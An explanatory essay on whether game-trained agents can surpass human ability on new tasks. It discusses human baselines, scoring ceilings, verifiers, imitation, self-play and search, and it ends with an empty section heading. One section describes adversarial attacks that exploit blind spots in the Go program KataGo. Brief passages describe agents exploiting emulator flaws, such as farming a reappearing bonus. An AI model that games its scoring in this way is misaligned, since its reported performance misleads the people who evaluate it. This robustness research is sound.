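# Whether game-trained agents generalise to tasks beyond human capability

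## What is being claimed, and the background needed to judge it

Game-trained agents are AI systems that learned all or an identifiable part of what they do by playing games or by copying recordings of play. Some play chess or Go better than any person. Newer ones can play games that were not in their training, with mixed success. It is an open question whether practice in games can enable an agent to do something new and do it better than any human could.

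Suppose an agent has learned to play a range of strategy and building games, always alongside a handful of other players. Someone then asks it to direct ten thousand players in one shared world towards a single objective, or to design, for a given site, load and stock of materials, a bridge that no engineer could have designed. The setting for the first task already exists. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership between Google DeepMind and the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe. Moufarek and Bolton hope that harder and harder game tasks "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world". In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) aim to build an agent that can do anything a human can do in any simulated 3D environment. Generalising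 to tasks that no human can do would go further than either of these aims.

Researchers train agents in games largely because agents can practise a great deal there at little expense. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained an agent on 700,000 different games, with episodes that last two minutes at normal speed. Games also have clear scores. In their environment, the reward is 1 at every moment when the player's goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Failure also harms nobody. Abi Raad and colleagues remark that if an agent crashes a spaceship in a video game, one can just restart the game. The EVE Online work likewise begins on an offline copy, away from live players. Trial and error on this scale is impossible with real bridges, for example, so it is attractive to let an agent learn in a game instead.

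Commercial games are harder than board games to run in large numbers and to check for success. Each running copy needs its own graphics processor, so Abi Raad and colleagues could not run hundreds or thousands at once. The games also don't report whether a player has completed an arbitrary task, so the team had to use software that reads text off the screen or ask people to watch recordings.

### Basic terms

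An *agent* is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that receives a survival game's screen image and presses keys to gather wood. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does, such as "when an enemy comes into view, take cover". Modern systems store this rule in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in words.

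Policies can be trained in different ways. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Abi Raad and colleagues collected recordings of people playing games and trained their agent to produce matching keyboard and mouse actions. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, which is how DeepMind's Deep Q-Network learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely through self-play, without using human games.

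Many recent agents start from a pretrained language or vision-language model. An agent's *base model* is that model before any game training. The base model of Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which plays 3D video games on instruction, is a version of Gemini.

A test is *zero-shot* when the agent attempts a new task without any training on it. Stooke and colleagues' agent played Capture the Flag zero-shot, because none of its 700,000 training games was Capture the Flag. A task is *out-of-distribution* when it differs from the training tasks in a stated respect, such as size, rules or kind of goal. A game on a map twice as large as any in training is out-of-distribution in size, even if its rules are familiar.

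The words "in a stated respect" matter because a policy can handle one kind of change but fail under another. Stooke and colleagues write that agents before theirs could cope with new layouts and opponents, but that a change of goal could bring "catastrophic failure". In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Atari experiments in which merely switching to another mode of the same game could make a trained policy fail.

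### Four cases

Results about game-trained agents differ in whether the agent had practised the task and whether it beat the best people. AlphaStar trained on StarCraft II and reached Grandmaster level, the league of the game's top-ranked human players, so its play was very strong but still within the human range. AlphaZero trained on chess and surpassed every human player. The SIMA Team (2025) reports in *SIMA 2* that, in two games kept out of training, the agent's performance was approaching that of people playing them for the first time.

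| | At or below human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained task** | AlphaStar in StarCraft II | AlphaZero in chess |
| **New task** | SIMA 2 in games outside its training | The claim at issue: no agreed example |

The ten thousand players and the bridge both belong in the lower right cell. AlphaZero passed human level and SIMA 2 coped with an unfamiliar game, but these results don't show that a single agent could do both, because the two agents were trained differently. AlphaZero practised one game at a time against itself. SIMA 2 learned mostly from recordings of human play. For the reinforcement learning that followed, the SIMA Team kept only those tasks in the main body that a human could complete within a time limit, so SIMA 2 had little practice at anything beyond human reach.

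The nearest candidate for the empty cell is probably *Game-TARS* (2025), which presents an agent trained across many games and then tested on browser games it had not seen. It reports "near-human or superior performance across most games". For the human baseline, the researchers recruited at least four people with no experience of the chosen games and took their best scores. Beating these newcomers is good evidence that the training carried over, but poor evidence that the agent exceeded human capability, since a newcomer's best score in a browser game may be far below an expert's.

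Some researchers doubt that even the lower left cell holds much. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues as writing that a language model given an unfamiliar game will meet "almost certain failure". Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this claim is now too sweeping. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without written instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the aim. Luo and colleagues list a best score of 81.17% with the benchmark's standard *harness*, the software that supplies a model's observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. With a different harness, the best score is close to 100%. The scores measure how efficiently a model acts compared with people, in games that people can also solve. They put general-purpose models near human level on new tasks, but the lower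 right cell is still empty.

### Three conditions

A result belongs in that cell, and counts in favour of game training, only if it meets three conditions. The task must lie outside the agent's training (*newness*). The result must exceed the human limit, meaning the best result people achieve on the task under stated conditions of time, tools and team size (*superiority*). The game training must have caused the result (*attribution*).

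The notation of Stooke and colleagues helps to make this exact. In their scheme a task *x* consists of a world (the layout and everyone's starting position), a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. A policy's score on *x* is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Let *V*(*g*, *x*) be the score of the agent with game training and *V*(*b*, *x*) the score of the same base model without it. Let *T* be the set of training tasks, and *H*(*x*) the human limit on *x*, in the same units as the score. For a test task *x*, the conditions are:

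- Newness: *x* ∉ *T*
- Superiority: *V*(*g*, *x*) > *H*(*x*)
- Attribution: *V*(*g*, *x*) > *V*(*b*, *x*)

The newness condition is easy to meet trivially, because a task includes its world. Moving a single crate produces an *x* formally outside *T*, but success on it proves almost nothing. Anyone who claims a task is new therefore has to say what changed. Luo and colleagues distinguish new maps, new modes and new games, but warn against treating these as a scale of difficulty. A new mode can change the rules, while two different games may share both controls and objectives.

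Besides the games on which the developers trained, *T* must include whatever the base model learned beforehand, and that may well include walkthroughs, recorded play and even a game's code. In SpireBench, a benchmark that the survey describes, researchers checked for such knowledge by renaming every term in the card game Slay the Spire, and found that part of the models' performance depended on it. The agent of Abi Raad and colleagues raises a similar problem. It learned no actions from the games held back for testing, but its visual components had trained on images from some of them. They had not trained on images from Goat Simulator 3, so Luo and colleagues treat the result for that game as the clean one.

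Whether an agent counts as superior to humans depends almost entirely on how one sets *H*, as the example of the four newcomers in the browser games shows. A single expert, a large team and an engineer with design software would each give a different value of *H* for the same bridge.

AlphaGo Zero meets the attribution condition almost automatically, because it had no base model and an untrained network plays Go badly. The condition is harder to meet when an agent starts from a model already trained on much of the internet. In October 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft without human help. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, they took about 27 hours, wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Luo and colleagues add that this was a single run on Easy difficulty, in which the agents acted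 through a programming library instead of a keyboard and mouse. People finish Minecraft too, so the run is not evidence of superiority. Even if a similar run beat every human team, the result might be due to the general model's skill at planning and writing code. Determining what game training contributed would require comparing versions of the agent with and without it.

The SIMA Team tested untrained base models on the games in the training set. Gemini Flash-Lite, the version underneath SIMA 2, succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, while the game-trained agent came close to experienced human players. The gap is large enough to attribute the agent's success on those games to its training, but the attribution condition requires the same comparison on the new task. The comparison also doesn't show what the agent learned from training. The base models did badly partly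 because they had trouble operating the controls. An agent that had only learned to use a keyboard and mouse would beat its base model in almost any video game, which would satisfy the inequality but give little reason to trust the agent with work outside games, such as a bridge.

### A trained agent and a training method

Many claims that "AI from games" has gone on to solve some further problem are about a training method, not a particular agent. Moufarek and Bolton write that AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go "with one algorithm". The developers used that algorithm to train a separate network for each game, and the chess network was no use for Go. Similarly, the reinforcement-learning system DreamerV3 used a single set of training settings on more than 150 tasks but, as Luo and colleagues note, learned a separate policy for each. SIMA 2, by contrast, uses the same weights across games.

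Engineers could build a simulator of loads and materials, define a score for bridge designs, and train an agent there from scratch with reinforcement learning. Its designs might surpass anything a person has drawn. That would be an impressive success for the method, but bridges would be the training task, so the result would belong in the upper right cell beside AlphaZero. The claim about game-trained agents would hold only if the policy trained on games produced the designs.

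Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained agent further on the new task, falls in between. Stooke and colleagues gave their agent another 100 million steps of practice on tasks it had not met before, which took about half an hour of computing in their set-up. Its scores could rise drastically over its zero-shot results, while agents that began from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely, so something in the weights evidently carried over. But the agent had by then practised the test task, so the task was no longer strictly new, and the result supports only the weaker claim that training in games makes later learning faster.

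The two claims also have different practical requirements. To rerun the method on the ten thousand players, someone must first build a simulation in which ten thousand artificial players behave enough like real people for the training to be useful. The simulation would be unnecessary if a trained agent could transfer its existing skill to the new task.

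## Setting the human limit and scoring results above it

Showing that an agent outperforms people on a task requires a value for *H*(*x*), the best result people achieve on it, and a scale that extends beyond that value. Neither is easy to get. "Beyond human" can also mean several things, and an agent may qualify in one sense while falling well short in another.

### Four grades of "beyond human"

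- *Faster or cheaper*: people can reach the same result, but need more time or money.
- *Best individual*: the result beats that of any single person working without help.
- *Best team*: the result beats that of the best team people could assemble, with good tools and ample time.
- *Out of human reach*: no number of people could achieve the result, whatever their tools and time.

Computers have worked out perfect play in chess endings with few pieces, so these endings show how the conclusion about an agent depends on how its play is scored. A *tablebase* lists whether best play leads to a win, a draw or a loss from every position with up to a given number of pieces. Programmers build it by starting from finished games, such as checkmates, and working backwards until they have covered every position.

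*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a six-piece tablebase to grade human moves from about 200 million online amateur games and 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. A move was a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Amateurs blundered often, and even the best players blundered at a non-trivial rate.

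In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) applied almost the same test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted its mistakes when the neural network chose moves alone and again when the program also ran 400 search simulations before each move.

| Ending (besides the kings) | Positions tested | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, with search |
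|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against nothing | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

In queen against rook endgames, Leela worked through nearly 1.6 million positions, far more than anyone would play, so it is certainly cheaper than a person. It made a mistake about once in 34,000 positions, which is probably better than the best individual could do, though the comparison is rough because the human players faced only positions that came up in their games. But Leela doesn't beat the best team, because anyone who looks up the moves in the free seven-piece tablebase on the chess site Lichess, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, makes no mistakes. For the same reason, no agent could put this task beyond human capability by playing it better.

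This verdict depends on counting the tablebase as a human tool. One version of the seven-piece tables takes up more than a hundred terabytes, and no number of people could have computed it by hand. But if *H* excluded everything people do with computers, a pocket calculator would count as superhuman, and the claim about game-trained agents would be far too easy to establish. For the bridge, *H* should be what a team of engineers can achieve with the best existing design software, because the agent would have to improve on their work to be worth using.

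The hardest part is establishing that a task is beyond human reach. If nobody has ever designed a certain kind of bridge, that may be because nobody has tried. There has to be a reason why people would fail, such as the task requiring reactions within a few milliseconds. The human limit can also rise as people learn from machines, so any stated limit needs a date. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, write that the surprising moves of AlphaZero and Leela have had a profound effect on the chess community.

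The human limit also differs between instances of the same task. Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or remaining time did. An agent might beat a human average only because it faced easier positions, so a fair comparison tests people and the agent on the same positions.

### Weak human baselines

Obstacle Tower is a 3D game in which the player climbs a tower by finding keys, pushing blocks and avoiding hazards before time runs out. The game generates new floors for each tower. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) took the human scores in *Obstacle Tower* from fifteen volunteers at Unity Technologies, which made the game. The volunteers had no particular skill at similar games and practised for five minutes. They cleared 15.6 floors on average on towers they had not seen before, and the best reached 21. The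 average fell to 9.3 when the visual style was also unfamiliar.

At first the weakness of this baseline did not matter, because the best trained agent cleared only 3.4 floors of an unseen tower. Unity then held a contest, whose winning agent averaged 19.4 floors, according to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*. That is 24% above the volunteers' average and so superhuman by that baseline, but Unity called it similar to the performance of experienced players. Songbin Choi, who placed third and had become an expert at the game while recording his own play, put human performance at around floor 30. By that standard the winner reached about two thirds of human level. The volunteers could not have reached floor 30, because their version of the game had 25 floors, while the later one had 100.

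The usual human baseline for Atari games has misled people about how agents compare with the best players. Researchers usually score a random player at 0% and a person with two hours of play at 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, placed the human world records on this scale and found that the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%, apparently twice human level. When they set the world records at 100% instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2%.

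Later agents have come much closer to the records. The agent introduced in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) averages more than 11,000% when scored against the two-hour baseline but only about 77% against the world records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent has yet averaged 80% against those records. Averages can also hide large differences between games. Agent57, an earlier system, beat the world record in Alien but scored about 61,500 in Berzerk, where the record is over a million. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) therefore rejects the claim that beating the usual baseline in all 57 standard games is superhuman performance.

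Beginners are a reasonable comparison for measuring how quickly an agent adapts, as with SIMA 2 in games outside its training, but they can't represent the human limit. Readers can tell which comparison was made only if researchers describe the people they tested. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examines language benchmarks, recommends reporting how many people took part, their training and their instructions, and publishing each person's results. *BetterBench* (2024) asks whether participants were average or expert performers. Individual results matter especially for claims of superiority, since an average over fifteen people gives little indication of what the best of them can do, let alone the best in the world.

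### Scores with a ceiling

Superiority requires *V*(*g*, *x*) > *H*(*x*), and a benchmark that caps scores at *H*(*x*) cannot distinguish this from a tie, even if the baseline is excellent. For example, if a benchmark divides the agent's score by the human limit and counts anything over 100% as 100%, an agent that equals the best human, one that narrowly beats them and one that is ten times better all get 100%.

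Capping scores at the human record keeps a few very high results from hiding poor ones in an average over many tasks. According to the score tables in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 scored about 306% of the human record in Assault and 4% in Alien, with random play as zero. The average of the two is 155%, which suggests a superhuman agent despite the very low score in Alien. With each game capped at 100%, the average is 52%. Across all the Atari games in the comparison, DreamerV3 averages 74% of the record without a cap and 38% with one. The capped average is better for judging whether an agent is good at all the tasks, but the uncapped score for each game is needed to tell whether it is superhuman at any of them.

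A task can have a maximum score even if nobody has added a cap. In Atari Boxing, the human record is 100 points, and DreamerV3 and the earlier agent MuZero also score 100. Success rates stop at 100%, because one player can't finish a game more completely than another. The ARC-AGI-3 scale also ends at 100%.

Time limits also affect whether an agent beats the human record. In Atlantis a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long the researchers let it play. People set their Atari records over several hours, whereas researchers often stopped agents after 5 or 30 minutes. When Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow with different limits, it broke no world records in 5 minutes, one in 30 minutes and three with no practical limit. They recommend stopping a game only after 5 minutes without reward, or after 100 hours, so that a capable agent has time to pass the record.

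### How to score what no person can do

*BetterBench* doesn't require a benchmark to report human scores if nobody can perform the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks for some other way to interpret the result, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts. Comparing a model with earlier ones can show progress, but not how much room for improvement remains, and experts may be unable to judge solutions to problems they can't solve themselves. There are several better ways to score such a task.

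Where someone has computed the optimum, researchers can count an agent's departures from it, as with Leela and the tablebases. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) did this for Go in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. They chose endings made up of independent regions, for which a mathematical solver can find perfect play. In 120 positions White could force a win by half a point. The solver won all 120 games as White against the superhuman Go program KataGo. When KataGo played White against the solver, it lost 11 of the 120 games. In one position, KataGo had not found the only winning move after a search of 200,000 steps.

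Beating people would not have revealed these errors. But the optimum is known only for small problems or those with a special structure. Even with computers, no one has worked out perfect play for the openings and middle games of chess and Go.

*Head-to-head ratings* work without an optimum. The Elo system used in chess predicts that a player with a lead of *d* rating points will score on average

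1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. A lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. No number on the scale stands for perfect play. A program can therefore have a huge lead over the best human and still be a long way from perfect.

Leela's self-play rating in the endgame tests was 3062, and few people have ever passed 2800 on the human scale. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Leela's rating comes from games between versions of itself. Highly rated programs can also fail in surprising ways. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Black can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and gave Black's best move about a 6% chance of winning. KataGo has also lost games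 to opponents designed to exploit its blind spots. Ratings are good evidence of which player is better against the usual opponents, but they don't measure how close a player is to perfect play.

A *verifier* checks whether a solution is correct, or how good it is, without having to find one. In Leela's puzzle, for example, once someone proposes the mating line, a simple program can confirm that it works by going through Black's moves and every possible reply. A verifier could therefore accept a solution that no human would have found. But it may confirm only that a solution is valid, which leaves open whether a better one exists or whether people could have found it too. It also checks only the requirements its programmer wrote down, so a program that tests whether a bridge can carry a given load will approve a design that nobody can build, as long as it can carry the load.

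Researchers can sometimes detect errors without a full verifier. Rotating or reflecting a chess position that has no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) therefore compares Leela's evaluations of 200,000 such positions before and after these transformations. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Matching evaluations prove much less, because a program can make the same mistake on every version of the board.

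A physics simulation can score designs such as bridges. It can test structures that no engineer would have drawn, and run thousands of tests before anyone buys steel. But the score applies only to the simulated bridge, so if the simulator leaves out wind, for example, an agent searching for high scores will tend to find designs that real wind would destroy.

Atari emulators, which simulate an old games console, have caused several such problems. Because the console always responded identically to the same actions, an algorithm could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Toromanoff and colleagues followed earlier advice to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. With this and two other corrections, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%. They also discovered by chance that a bug could stop the game BattleZone from ever ending.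 In Bank Heist, an agent kept collecting the same reappearing bonus instead of pursuing a good score. Similar checks on a bridge simulator would vary the loads and materials, repeat the test in independent software and, for the most promising designs, build a physical model.

The last method uses a *proven bound*, a value that has been mathematically proven to be unbeatable. If a proof shows that no schedule can finish a set of jobs in under 10 hours, and an agent's schedule takes 11, the agent's schedule is at most one hour longer than the optimum. It may be closer, since the proof doesn't guarantee that a 10-hour schedule exists, so a loose bound can make a perfect solution look mediocre. In some games, however, the bound equals the best possible result.

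### The attacker-defender game

In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a game with an exact rule for perfect play. The board has levels numbered from 0 to *K*, with pieces on some of them. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level *K*, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces first.

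Each piece at level *l* has a *potential* of 2^(−(*K*−*l*)), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses sets by tossing a coin. The defender can always win if the total potential at the start is below 1, and the attacker can always win otherwise.

With *K* = 3, a piece at level 0 has a potential of 1/8, so seven pieces total 7/8. If the attacker splits them into four and three, the defender destroys the four, and the other three move to level 1, where each is worth 1/4 and the total is 3/4. The attacker splits these into two and one, the defender destroys the two, and the last piece moves to level 2. The defender destroys it on the next turn and wins. With eight pieces the total is 1, and the attacker can split them evenly each time. Four pieces survive the first turn, two survive the second, and the one that survives the third reaches the top. With *K* = 20, the threshold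 is 2^20, or 1,048,576, pieces at level 0, and the defender can still win against one piece fewer.

The defender's winning strategy is always to destroy the set with the higher potential. The surviving set then has at most half the total. Its potential doubles when its pieces move up, so the new total is no larger than the old one. If the total begins below 1, it stays below 1, so no piece can reach level *K*, where a single piece has a potential of 1.

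Raghu and colleagues could make the game harder for the defender by moving the starting potential closer to 1, which leaves less room for error, or by increasing *K*, which makes games longer and feedback rarer. They trained defenders with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and all three did noticeably worse at harder settings. A network with no hidden layers can represent the rule, but two of the algorithms struggled to learn it with such a network and did better with deeper ones. Even then, some agents offered a choice between a set containing one piece and an empty set sometimes chose to destroy the empty one, and did so more often as *K* grew.

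The agents also had trouble when conditions changed. Defenders trained against a perfect attacker did worse against a weaker one that played differently. Agents trained with a large *K* did worse the further *K* fell below its training value. The researchers did not test agents trained on small boards on larger ones, because those agents would have had no chance to learn how much pieces on the additional levels are worth.

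The exact rule also showed that the share of correct moves can be a misleading score. The researchers trained a second network to copy the perfect move in each position. This network chose the perfect move more often than the reinforcement-learning agent but won less often. It made more of the mistakes that turn a winning position into a losing one, particularly when *K* was large.

A person who knows the formula can also play this game perfectly. With a million pieces the calculation is tedious, but it requires only counting, multiplication and addition, which a spreadsheet could do at once. The human limit therefore equals the optimum, and no agent can exceed it. If an agent learned on small boards and then played perfectly at *K* = 20, that would be strong evidence that it can extrapolate, but not that it is better than the best team, or even than one person working by hand with enough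 time.

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation with binary numbers identifies every winning move, however many heaps there are. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim and found that it could handle boards with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its network was no better than chance at identifying which player was winning.

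## Where performance above human level comes from in game training

The Nim agent learned to play well on small boards without seeing a person play, but its skill did not extend to larger boards. How well an agent's skill transfers to a new task depends partly on where that skill came from. Some agents surpass their human examples by averaging out people's mistakes. Others learn from the results of their own play, with or without searching through possible future moves.

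### Imitation that beats its teachers

An agent trained to copy people can sometimes outperform the best of them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence*. They trained networks to predict the next character in text records of human chess games, without a board or the rules as input, and kept only players below a chosen rating. Two of the networks, trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300, played at a level of around 1500.

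Suppose three players face a position with one good move. Each player finds it half the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't make. A network that has learned from all three gives the good move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6. If it picks moves in those proportions, it is right half the time, as the players are, but if it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time. A setting called *temperature* controls this. At 1 the network follows the proportions it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely move.

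Zhang and colleagues prove that a network at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally. Let *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ be the teachers' expected scores. A perfect copy of their combined play scores

(*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

which is never more than the largest of them. At a low temperature the network in effect takes a majority vote, and a vote can beat every voter. It can also combine specialists. If one teacher knows openings, another knows endings, and each plays at random elsewhere, the informed move comes out ahead in both.

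The network trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the same move as Stockfish, a strong chess program, 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. The gain came mainly from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

Voting fails when the teachers share a mistake. If all three players made the same mistake 60% of the time, the network would make it every time and play worse than they do. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its teachers' moves were too similar. They did find less variety in moves as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, so the explanation is plausible but not certain.

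All of these networks played chess far below the human limit, so their results show only that imitation can beat the people in the recordings, which is much easier than beating the best human players. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence of solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". The method also needs recordings in which people at least sometimes make the right choice. Nobody has recorded a successful attempt to direct ten thousand players towards one objective, so there is nothing to vote on. Imitation could still teach an agent useful parts of the job, such as reading a map or giving an order.

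### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can train an agent without examples of human moves because it needs only a score for the result. A recent example comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game played on a grid. Each player starts with one general, gathers an army and tries to capture the opponent's general, while seeing only the cells near their own territory. Each player makes one move every half second.

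In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka describes training the project's first agent to imitate play from 16,320 games, each with at least one player rated 70 or more on the site's scale. The resulting policy was rated 61, around 150th place, so in this case imitation did not surpass the strong players it learned from. Self-play took the agent to about 100th, but it attacked all the time, and people who defended patiently could beat it. Adding rewards for holding land, armies and castles, and using a pool of earlier versions as opponents, brought it into the top 25. It still won only about 10% of games against the very best humans.

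In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped the human games and the extra rewards for the second agent. It started with random weights, played against itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In simplified form, the network predicts the result from each position, and training compares that prediction with the actual result. If the network predicted +0.2 and the player won, the difference is +0.8, and training makes the moves that led to the win more likely. After an unexpected loss, it makes the moves that led there less likely. This procedure doesn't refer to how a person would play, so it doesn't hold the agent to human level.

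The procedure needs some successes to learn from. On a normal map the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and a player moving at random almost never captures the opposing general. Straka and colleagues therefore started training with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages as the agent improved. They also built a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. Extra rewards still helped in shorter experiments, but the agents that received them led by 150 rating points after one day of training and by only 90 after two, so this kind of human guidance seems to matter less with more training.

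After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Straka reports 199 wins and 70 losses against the two highest-ranked humans. Straka and colleagues later counted 221 wins and 85 losses, with records of 189–67 against one player and 32–18 against the other. Straka also reports 260 billion training steps. If the final run lasted about 39,000 rounds of training, the published settings suggest a total nearer 80 billion, counting both players' moves, so the larger figure may count something else.

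These results show that the agent outperforms the best individuals at fast one-against-one play, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform on new tasks. The game also has team and free-for-all modes with nearly the same rules, and the simulator supports them, but Straka and colleagues trained and tested the agent only with two players. Its network can output only nine actions for each cell of the grid (pass, or send all or half of an army in one of four directions), so it could not express a bridge design, for example.

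### Self-play with search

The Generals.io agent plays straight from its network. AlphaZero also looks ahead. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, its estimate of the final result.
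2. A tree search tries out sequences of moves from that position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good values so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, *π*.
3. AlphaZero picks a move using *π*, and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends with a result *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves towards *π* and *v* moves towards *z*.

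The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small penalty on large weights,

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where the sum runs over the legal moves *a*. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 5%, but the search discovers that the favourite loses the queen three moves later. The search might then spend 20% of its visits on the favourite and 70% on the other move. The network learns to produce something closer to those numbers without searching. Next time, the search starts from better suggestions and can find subtler errors.

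The network and the search each make up for a weakness in the other. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives some 729 million sequences of just six moves, so without good suggestions from the network, the search spends most of its computation on poor moves. The network alone misses concrete threats, which is why Leela made far fewer endgame mistakes when it used search.

The search needs a model of the task that specifies which moves are legal, what position each one leads to, and who has won at the end. In chess, the rules supply all of this. For a bridge, a physics simulator could supply much of it by calculating the effect of adding a beam. Ten thousand players are much harder to model, because the result of an order depends on how people respond to it. AlphaZero predicts its opponent's replies as if the opponent played the way it does, which is a poor way to predict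 thousands of people with their own aims. MuZero, a related agent, learns a model instead of receiving one, but it does so by practising the game concerned.

AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, so it would guide the search poorly even if the search had a perfect model of Go. AlphaZero's search and training loop carry over to Go, but the knowledge that makes the search efficient has to be learned again.

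### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

AlphaZero-style programs can be much stronger than any person and still lose to opponents that an amateur could easily beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat KataGo. The attackers played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they were not good at Go in the ordinary sense.

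In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. One attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, leads it to build a ring-shaped group, which it treats as safe until it can no longer prevent the capture. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

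In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether defences could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already stopped the original attacker by starting some of KataGo's self-play training games from positions taken from the attack. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the defended versions. They also trained a defender through nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to counter it.

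| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attack positions, December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| With attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| With more attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

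KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps per move. The new attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but attackers could still win. Tseng and colleagues also replaced its usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and ring attacks beat that version too. They think self-play may be the cause, since an agent that plays only opponents like itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

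A task includes the other players' policies, so Go against a strong conventional player and Go against a ring attacker are different tasks *x*. KataGo is far above *H*(*x*) on the first and well below it on the second, where even a novice can learn the defence quickly. The defenders learned to beat the attacks they met in training but failed against slight variations, so practice removed particular mistakes without producing a general understanding of ring-shaped groups.

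The attacks on KataGo don't show that a game-trained agent must fail at every new task. The attackers searched for the positions KataGo plays worst, whereas nobody chooses a bridge site to defeat the designer. The danger is greater when an agent directs ten thousand players, because some of them might well look for ways to exploit it.

### What AlphaZero knew that grandmasters did not

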